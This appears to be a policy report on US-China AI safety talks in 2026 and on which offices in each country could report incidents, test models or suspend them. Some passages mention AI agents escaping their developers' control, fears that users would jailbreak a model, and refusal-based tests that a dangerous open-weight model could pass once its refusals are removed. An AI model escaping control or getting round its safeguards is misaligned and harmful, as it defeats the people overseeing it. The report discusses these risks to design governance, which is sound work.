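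By September Bessent was publicly preparing for Xi's visit to Washington. IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he called for guardrails and closer communication between the "world's two leading AI powers". When a reporter asked on 7 September about an AI dialogue in the coming weeks, however, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI (邵 and 冯, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*, 2026).

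Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Afterwards, Bessent said the talks were successful and focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The officials discussed creating a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

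The Chinese account gave AI far less prominence. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes trade talks among He, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and adds in one sentence that they also discussed AI. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A ministry spokesperson said follow-up work would continue under the same mechanism.

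This was a change from Geneva, where diplomats and security officials had led the talks. The trade negotiators were already in their eighth round, so AI gained a forum that meets often and is led on both sides by people close to their presidents. A vice premier can also summon several ministries, which a regional department of the Foreign Ministry cannot. But neither Bessent nor He runs an office that tests models, and trade talks also have to cover tariffs and farm goods, which leaves less time for AI. Negotiators may also be tempted to give up a safety measure in return for a commercial concession.

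### The September texts

Xi's three-day visit to Washington ended on 26 September. The governments agreed to set up the incident channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House published its terms in a fact sheet, which Berkowitz quotes. The table compares them with translations from two Chinese sources. The first row gives the Foreign Ministry's answer to a question about American terminology, from 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The other rows give the summary in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

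| Subject | White House | Chinese sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to call the technology | The two sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" or "SI" | China "attaches importance to" the US position and "respects" the US wording |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Agenda | "risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits related to artificial intelligence |
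| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Communication channel for incidents related to artificial intelligence |
| Next meeting | By November | Set for November |

The only clear conflict is over the name. According to the White House, both governments agreed to use "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said it respected Washington's choice of words but did not adopt them. The Trump administration treats the term as a synonym for "AI", but many researchers reserve it for systems far more capable than people. By that definition no SI incident has ever happened, which could give an official an excuse not to report an embarrassing accident. A careful agreement would avoid this problem by listing the events it covers.

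The remaining differences are small, and some may come from Caixin's editors, since Caixin summarized the terms rather than quoting them. More seriously, Berkowitz notes that the American terms do not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. The terms also left the companies free to develop what they liked. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

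### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said in a speech nine days earlier that the meeting would advance the dialogue.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), citing the Xinhua news agency, reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This wording covers AI in general and does not mention the armed forces. Trump said separately that both leaders wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

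The military understanding is known from what Bessent said on CNBC the day after the summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length, and his descriptions don't quite match. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

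Bessent's first description would forbid a ship's defence system from firing at an incoming missile without waiting for the crew's approval. His last would probably allow it, since shooting down one missile is not launching a major operation. Militaries have strong reasons to want the looser rule, because a sailor may not have time to approve each shot.

The word "involved" is no clearer, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is involved but may not have exercised any judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He fears that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations.

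The leaders left this understanding out of their written statements. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on the same day and reaffirmed in a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Since officials cleared that text with three governments, they could presumably have cleared a sentence about AI with two. Perhaps Trump and Xi reached their understanding too late in the day, or perhaps one government didn't want to commit to exact words.

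Bessent attributed the AI understanding to Trump and Xi alone. Putin, who commands one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals, was in the same city, but nothing in Bessent's account suggests that anyone asked him to join. The terms announced in September do not describe a way for other countries to join.

The Lima commitment is narrower but firmer, because its sentence can be quoted back to either government. In a dispute over Shenzhen, Chinese officials could cite Xi's general remark about human control and say they had never agreed to anything more specific.

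### The November chip rules

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips through an interim rule. The rule increases scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. It also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips and servers, which they had been able to rent in data centres abroad without importing them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

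The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint. So the leader of the American side in the AI dialogue also heads a department that helped write the newest restriction on Chinese AI. This could help the dialogue, because He Lifeng can complain about chips to someone who can act on his complaints, but it could just as easily make chips the main subject of every meeting on AI safety.

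Bessent sees no contradiction. He told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. A Chinese official could reasonably answer that a country trying to slow its rival's AI industry will also use safety talks for that purpose, the suspicion Sullivan described. The two governments can exchange warnings about accidents without settling this argument, but they would have to settle it before agreeing on limits, because a cap on computing power would preserve whatever lead the Americans had when it took effect.

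The rule therefore tests whether the 2026 talks are more durable than the Geneva talks. So far most of the relationship has held up, and Beijing evidently has not broken off contact over the rule. Xi met Trump as planned and, in the Chinese account, called for closer coordination on AI safety. Trade officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss agriculture, as News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports. Military officials held a working group in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November on preventing unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

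It is less certain that Washington could gain Chinese cooperation by relaxing its controls. Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few while they develop their own. If they don't want the chips already on offer, permission to buy more would be a weak incentive. Access to better chips, or to rented ones, might be a much stronger incentive if Remler is right that they are short of computing power.

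Congress may tighten the controls further. Lawmakers plan to add several China measures to the annual defence bill in December, according to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report. The proposals would strengthen congressional oversight of chip licences, track licensed chips, and close loopholes that give access to restricted chips through cloud services. Tracking chips would also help verify an AI treaty. But Chinese officials may find the technology harder to accept as a neutral tool for inspectors if it is first used as an American export control.

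### The round announced for 27 November

The AI dialogue itself is the best place to look for damage from the chip rule, but as of 4 December it is unclear whether the round planned for 27 November took place, and therefore who attended or what they agreed. The Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had formally confirmed the round. It said that preparations were under way within the trade mechanism and that the two teams were working out the agenda and the participants in person and online.

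Three details give reason for caution about the announcement. On 24 November, three days before the supposed meeting, Caixin still reported that the next round was set for November, without naming a day. The 27th was the Friday after Thanksgiving, an awkward date for American officials, though they could have met by video. The udn article also says the September meeting set a deadline of the fourth quarter, which ends a month after the deadline in the White House's terms.

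If the round did take place, the governments may have had little to announce, or may have preferred to work quietly. If it did not, the cause may have been the chip rule, a crowded calendar, or a decision to wait for the leaders' next meeting. The governments could also be counting the discussion in Shenzhen as the promised November meeting, although that would make the dialogue little more than an item on the presidents' agenda. A missed date would be more worrying if officials could not offer another.

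Military talks between the two countries offer a useful comparison. After the September summit, Beijing revealed that the two armed forces were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications. The Korea Times, citing the South China Morning Post, says that the memorandum was still unfinished in November and that differing views within the US administration had slowed progress. Soldiers already know what a collision between two ships is, but officials have yet to define an AI incident, so they can expect AI talks to take longer.

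### A ceiling or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours constraints on Chinese AI development, has suggested that September's results may be close to the most the two governments can achieve. The record supports him well. From Lima to Shenzhen, the two governments have accepted only steps that were easy for them to take. They have agreed to keep people in charge of decisions that leaders want to make anyway, and to warn each other about accidents that neither wants. The texts contain no provision for companies to change what they build or for governments to reveal anything they would rather hide.

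Others see the talks as a beginning. Analysts quoted by CBS News acknowledged that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but thought its steps mattered because they set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times in November that the presidents had already reached consensus on a range of issues, and that their working teams should now put those understandings into practice. On this view, the communiqués matter less than whether officials keep meeting between summits. Military and trade officials met in November, but it is unclear whether the officials responsible for AI did.

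Optimists can also point to progress since Geneva. In 2024 the two governments could not agree on a joint text or a project. In September 2026 they announced closely matching terms for a channel and a dialogue. This is more than symbolic, provided that officials build the channel. But it's weak evidence that the governments will accept more demanding steps, since their quick progress could soon stop at modest commitments. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be stronger evidence, because a government that explains how it tests a model also reveals which dangers it looks for and which it might miss.

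Private experts could do some of the preparation. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University run Track 2 talks, and Brookings hosted a discussion in October on practical approaches to the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Private experts can try out a definition or a test without committing their governments, and they can keep meeting when officials stop, which would have been useful after Geneva. It is harder to tell how much they have influenced the official texts. The limits that scientists have endorsed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety go well beyond anything in the September terms, so agreement among experts has not been enough to persuade governments on the more demanding questions.

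The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi, who have met three times this year. Each meeting has given officials a deadline. Wu thinks the Republican Party's setbacks in the November midterm elections have not changed Trump's approach to China. But the Woodside channel also had the backing of both presidents, and it did not continue after Trump replaced Biden.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, which Trump is hosting at his golf resort in Doral, near Miami (Gândul, *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami*, 2026). In July, sources told Patrick (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026) that the United States was treating the summit as a setting for that meeting. Most of the business reported so far concerns trade. Reuters expects the leaders to finish the tariff cuts and decide what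 happens to the tariff truce. As of 4 December, no preparations on AI have been reported. The leaders could still improve on September's outcome with little effort by putting the military understanding in writing and naming the office on each side that will respond when the other reports an incident.

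## The United States: who could make and keep a commitment

As of 4 December 2026, President Trump could promise China that his officials would pass on what they knew about a serious AI incident, but they might not know about it, because no federal law specifically requires AI developers to report incidents. He could also offer to exchange test methods, but American officials test frontier models only when the companies let them.

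### Who does what

Asia Society's analysts group American offices by the five functions a frontier AI agreement would require. The table uses their grouping and adds the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in October.

| Function | Offices that come closest | What they lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical evaluation | CAISI; the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Power to demand a model or delay its release |
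| National-security review | The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks; the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | A remit that extends well beyond cybersecurity |
| Industrial policy | The Commerce Department; the White House science office | A settled role in decisions about releasing models |
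| Diplomacy | Treasury, which leads the talks with China; the State Department | At Treasury, enough staff; at State, the lead |
| Political authorization | The president, his chief of staff and the Super Intelligence Force | A law that lets them stop a dangerous model |

CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other federal office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. But its standing within the administration is much weaker. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who once ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluation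 reports while they implemented a new executive order. The office may also have been renamed, as the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The pause in publication matters for diplomacy as well as science, because Chinese researchers could learn from published reports how Americans test models without waiting for the two governments to negotiate an exchange. CAISI also assesses Chinese companies' models. Asia Society's analysts describe some American assessments of this kind as politicized, so Beijing may not accept CAISI as a neutral partner.

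The nuclear laboratories have a longer record of secret testing. Since April 2024, they and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, have tested in a Top Secret environment whether Anthropic's models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. They and Anthropic also developed programs, called classifiers, that detect dangerous nuclear requests. Other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is a useful precedent for an exchange with China because it suggests that officials can share a safeguard without sharing the weapons knowledge behind it. But this work covers only nuclear and radiological risks, and a common test for biological weapons would need other specialists.

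Among the security offices, the NSA has the most influence and the Office of the National Cyber Director has pushed hardest to lead. Asia Society's analysts consider the cyber director's office poorly suited to lead at home, because it specializes in defending networks and the issue is broader than cybersecurity. They also doubt that the NSA should join the early talks with China, because it is an intelligence agency. CISA might be better placed to receive incident reports because it works openly with hospitals and utilities, but WilmerHale's lawyers expect Congress to ask how far recent cuts to its staff and budget have weakened its ability to respond to attacks.

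### The executive order of 2 June

Trump has tried to connect the testers with the security agencies through an executive order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber skills. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let companies that run essential services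 use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. General release could come later.

Every step depends on the developer's consent. The order sets no penalty for a company that refuses, and it gives the government no power to delay a model that does alarmingly well on the benchmark. Officials may not use this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps its existing powers under other laws.

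Even this order was scaled back from a broader version. Trump postponed signing that version on 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14 (BGR Group, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*). The final version added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. However, it never mentions CAISI, and it doesn't list Commerce among those the NSA's director consults about which models to cover. CAISI, the office with the most testing experience, therefore has no guaranteed say in which models are covered.

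The order covers the wrong danger for the minimal institution. American and Chinese officials would find it easiest to share tests for weapons of mass destruction, but the benchmark measures only cyber skills, which both governments want to keep secret. The order also creates no duty to report an accident. It sets up a clearinghouse, led by Treasury, through which companies can voluntarily work with officials to find and fix software flaws. Treasury could perhaps extend it to AI incidents, and since Treasury also leads the talks with China, a warning could reach Chinese officials quickly. But a company has much more reason to hide that an agent has escaped its control than to hide a flaw in someone else's software.

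### Where officials can compel companies

The strongest federal power over AI companies comes from export-control law. In June 2026 the government used it to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials feared that foreign adversaries or non-state groups would trick the model into ignoring its safeguards ("jailbreak" it). However, they had no power to make Anthropic submit the model for testing.

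This power is a poor basis for an incident channel because it governs who may have a technology and would not help officials learn about an accident inside an American laboratory. It can also backfire. Asia Society's analysts suggest the order may have encouraged foreign companies and governments to consider Chinese open-source models, which Washington cannot withdraw.

Criminal law helps only after a break-in. The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to enter a computer illegally. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate such cases, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Investigators can demand a company's logs, but would probably be reluctant to share them with Chinese officials while a case was open. Prosecutors would also usually have to prove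 intent, which is difficult when nobody told the AI agent to attack.

President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump has rescinded, based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents power over industry. So a president may be able to require reports without new legislation, but the next president can drop the requirement on the first day in office.

California, New York and Illinois have filled part of the gap with laws that require developers to report incidents or undergo audits. The California law, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of 72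 hours. Even that would be far too slow for a government trying to work out whether it was under attack. States also cannot make treaties, and they need the consent of Congress for other agreements with a foreign power, so a federal office would have to collect their reports and deal with Beijing.

Congress could remove these laws before it replaces them. One proposal, the Frontier AI Act, would override some state rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Those clearly include the risk of an incident with effects in China.

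### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration prefers company promises to rules. On 29 September, six companies signed what the White House calls an accord on super intelligence. They committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". At the time, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

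The companies now have deadlines. Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

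The controls should help to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". An incident channel would have to cover such events, so by February the companies may be collecting much of the information that officials need. But none of the deadlines announced on 3 December is for a report to the government, so a company could find a serious escape, tell only its auditor and its board, and still meet them all.

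Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in AI. If the period began with the announcement, its recommendations are due on 1 February.

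A president can create such a group without Congress, but it has only the powers its members already hold, and they all have other full-time jobs. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, the Force will look at how companies now report AI breaches and how the government could respond better under existing law. That wording makes it unlikely that the group will ask Congress for a mandatory reporting system.

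The Force still narrows the expertise-authority gap. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, while Bessent leads the talks with China, and both can reach the president. If an alert arrived from Beijing, they could get an answer from the government's cyber experts and approval to send it. They might not get a good assessment of a model's behaviour, because neither CAISI nor the nuclear laboratories has a named representative in the group. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

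Clayton's position may cause more trouble than his background, because Chinese officials would suspect espionage if the head of American intelligence sent them questions about their computer systems. He also has instructions to keep the United States ahead, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He could run the policy process in Washington while CAISI or another civilian office handled the questions to and from Beijing.

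### Congress after the midterm elections

Only Congress can give these offices lasting power over companies, and the November elections changed who controls it. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

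Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the most relevant bill, the FRONTIER Act, in June, before the election. It would require developers to report incidents, assess safety continuously and accept independent audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is revising the bill to expand incident reporting and to require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

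Other lawmakers would divide the work differently. Senator Mark Warner wants NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, to lead a process for testing models. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security, rather than Commerce, the power to shut systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until Congress had created a new federal agency. Any of these proposals could supply part of what an international agreement needs, but Congress would spread the functions over even more offices if it combined them carelessly.

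None of the bills has an easy path. If Trump vetoed one, overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, which means winning over about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special House panel on AI because it would take business away from them. Democrats are investigating how Commerce approved chip sales to China, and may not want to give the same department an emergency power over AI companies.

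More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which for now plans to rely on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what caused an incident. It would have little need to do this if companies had to report incidents to a federal office.

### Political understandings, agreements and treaties

A promise to China can take several legal forms. They differ in what Congress has to do, but much less in how well they survive a change of president.

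| Form | What it needs from Congress | Legal force | How a later president can drop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political understanding | No vote; the State Department reports significant ones | None | By ignoring it |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | No vote; the State Department reports it | Binding under international law | Usually by giving notice |
| Executive agreement with Congress's approval | A law, passed before or after the negotiations | Binding under international law | Usually by giving notice, though the law remains |
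| Treaty | Consent of two-thirds of the senators present | Binding under international law | In practice, by giving notice |

The understandings reached in Lima and Shenzhen belong in the first row, as did the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump abandoned in 2018 without asking Congress. A treaty is much harder to make but only somewhat harder to leave. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. When members of Congress challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without settling who had the power to end a treaty. Congress passed a law in 2023 to stop a president from leaving NATO unilaterally, but no court has tested it.

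A treaty would therefore be a poor use of effort for an incident channel. The president could agree to exchange warnings on his own authority, because the promise would bind only officials. He would need a law to impose new duties on American companies, and that law would be more durable than the agreement. Suppose Congress required companies to report incidents, Trump agreed to share the serious ones with Beijing, and his successor let the channel lapse. Companies would still have to report, and the office receiving their reports would still have its staff, so a later president could reopen the channel in weeks. The Geneva talks left nothing comparable in place when they ended.

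### The smallest change in the law

Trump could accept a severity scale and name an office to answer Beijing without any help from Congress. To make the rest of the minimal institution reliable, he would need a short law that:

- required frontier developers to tell one federal office about incidents above an agreed grade within hours, and to send a fuller account later;
- let that office demand logs and answers, and pass a limited account to a foreign government without exposing trade secrets;
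- gave CAISI and the nuclear laboratories the right to test the most capable models for help with weapons of mass destruction before release;
- let a senior official suspend a model briefly if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act already contains versions of the first and last powers. The second needs the most careful drafting, because companies will hide embarrassing details that they expect to reach a Chinese competitor. If Congress will pass only one of the four, it should choose the duty to report, since officials cannot warn anyone about an incident they have not heard of.

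### Licensing and the American lead

Many people in Washington would call this a licensing system. Asia Society's analysts say some see even the voluntary review in the June order as the beginning of one. Trump argues that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage.

The charge is unfair to the reporting duty, because a company that reports an accident does not need anyone's permission to continue. It applies much better to the powers to insist on testing a model and to suspend it, which together give officials something close to a veto, whatever the law calls it. Supporters of the law would do better to admit this and argue about the drawbacks.

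How much testing would hurt American developers depends on whether the delays add up. If every American model had to wait 30 days for a government test, each would reach customers a month later, but engineers could work on the next model during the wait, so the delay would stay at a month instead of growing. Researchers at MIRI put the American lead at about six months. Losing one of those months in the market would hurt, though less than opponents suggest if the company could still use the model internally. A suspension that also stopped development would be more serious, because a competitor could then catch up.

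The potential for abuse of a shutdown power is a better reason for caution. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that officials could use the power against companies they dislike or models whose output they want to censor. The White House's removal of Burns over his time at Anthropic makes this worry hard to dismiss. The paper calls for a clear threshold for government action and a hearing before a judge. Anthropic has offered lawmakers one such threshold: a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

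Anthropic's threshold is sensible for shutting down a model but far too high for reporting an incident. An agent that stopped a Chinese port's bookings for an hour would fall well below it, yet Beijing would want to know immediately whether it was under attack. A law could use a lower threshold for reports and Anthropic's for suspensions. To prevent officials from misusing this power without delaying them in an emergency, it could let a suspension take effect at once but expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. An American company might still lose ground to a Chinese one during those days. Congress would find that easier to accept if officials in Beijing could and would stop a Chinese model that posed the same danger.

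## China: who could make and keep a commitment

The Chinese government can keep a chatbot from the public, and it did something similar in 2023. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese companies delayed their launches for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, finished its rules on generative AI. No American office has comparable control over releases. But the CAC built its system to control what chatbots tell people, which requires different tests from those that show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. As of 4 December 2026, President Xi could promise to block a dangerous release more credibly than President Trump could, but Chinese officials would have no settled way of knowing which release to block.

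### How a chatbot gets approved

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file the model with the CAC. It submits documents including the assessment report, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and forwards them to Beijing. Asia Society's analysts call this filing system the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI and say the CAC works on it with technical bodies such as CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre.

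The company does the testing itself or hires someone to do it, following a standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that won't discuss China at all.

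A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but declines to explain would pass a test that checks only whether it refuses. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities would first try to get round the refusals or train them away, then measure how much the model helps a novice. That takes chemists and weeks of work, and the result can't be judged against a list of approved answers. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) acknowledges this, and adds that developers cannot repair every copy once a model is public.

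The filing rules also do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so an agent could escape from a Chinese laboratory before the CAC had received any filing about it.

China's AI regulation will probably continue to focus on content. Sheehan and Singer (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025) say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) reports that the CAC and other agencies have stepped up enforcement in 2026, mostly over the labelling of AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

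### Who does what

The table sorts Chinese offices by the same five functions as the American ones, drawing mainly on Asia Society's account of mid-2026.

| Function | Offices that come closest | What they lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical evaluation | The CAC, through its filing system; research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory | At the CAC, a test for dangerous capabilities; at the institutes, power over companies |
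| National-security review | The Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; the armed forces | A known arrangement for testing frontier models with the institutes in secret |
| Industrial policy | The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which does the planning; the industry, science and commerce ministries | A focus on the safety of frontier models |
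| Diplomacy | The Foreign Ministry; Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the trade talks | Authority over the security services and the military |
| Political authorization | Xi, the Politburo Standing Committee and the party's commissions | One body responsible for all of frontier AI |

Chinese ministries hold equal rank, so none can give another orders. The Foreign Ministry is in the weakest position because it lacks the technical staff and budget to direct the others, and it relies on outside experts such as those at Tsinghua University. The Commerce Ministry can restrict exports, but the National Development and Reform Commission can step in when a case involves strategic technology. Even the Cyberspace Administration of China shares authority with the Ministry of Public Security, whose Cybersecurity Protection Bureau regulates the security of company networks.

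The military reports to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, separately from the civilian ministries. One of the commission's departments has teams in cities such as Shenzhen that look for commercial breakthroughs the armed forces could use. If a diplomat promised that the military would restrict its use of AI, no civilian ministry could enforce the promise.

Only the party bodies above the ministries can settle disputes between ministries. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees the CAC. Zhuang Rongwen, who has headed the CAC since 2018, also runs the commission's office and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on both this commission and the Central National Security Commission, so Asia Society's analysts expect the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top leaders quickly. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang works through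 the Central Science and Technology Commission, which coordinates state programmes in AI and semiconductors. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing supervises industry. A commitment on frontier models would affect the responsibilities of Cai, Ding and Zhang, as well as those of He Lifeng, who would negotiate it.

### Can a one-party state simply decide?

For some, but not all, kinds of decision, Xi need only give the order. He doesn't have to win over a legislature or worry that a court will suspend his policy. The bureaucracy can also move quickly. Within four months of the release of the first Safety Governance Framework in 2024, TC260 had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out.

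But somebody has to tell Xi that an order is needed. He cannot judge whether a model would help a terrorist, and the people who could judge work in institutes several levels below him. Each ministry that handles their findings on the way up has its own interests. Asia Society's analysts call the system "fragmented by design". Since the party congress of 2022, they write, Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting all of AI under one chain of command. This keeps any subordinate from becoming too powerful, but it also leaves nobody below Xi responsible for the whole problem.

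Companies can also stall. The National Data Administration, which the government set up in 2023, has reportedly met resistance in its early efforts to list the data that big technology firms hold. Firms that guard their data from the state might also be slow to hand over embarrassing test results.

The belief is therefore right about prohibitions but much weaker on promises that require years of technical work. For those promises, China's main advantage over the United States is continuity. Zhuang has run the CAC for eight years, whereas CAISI's director lasted four days. But an internal party directive can begin and lapse without public notice. If a president abandoned a reporting law, American newspapers would report it, but US officials might learn that a Chinese directive had lapsed only when an alert failed to arrive.

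### The people who can test

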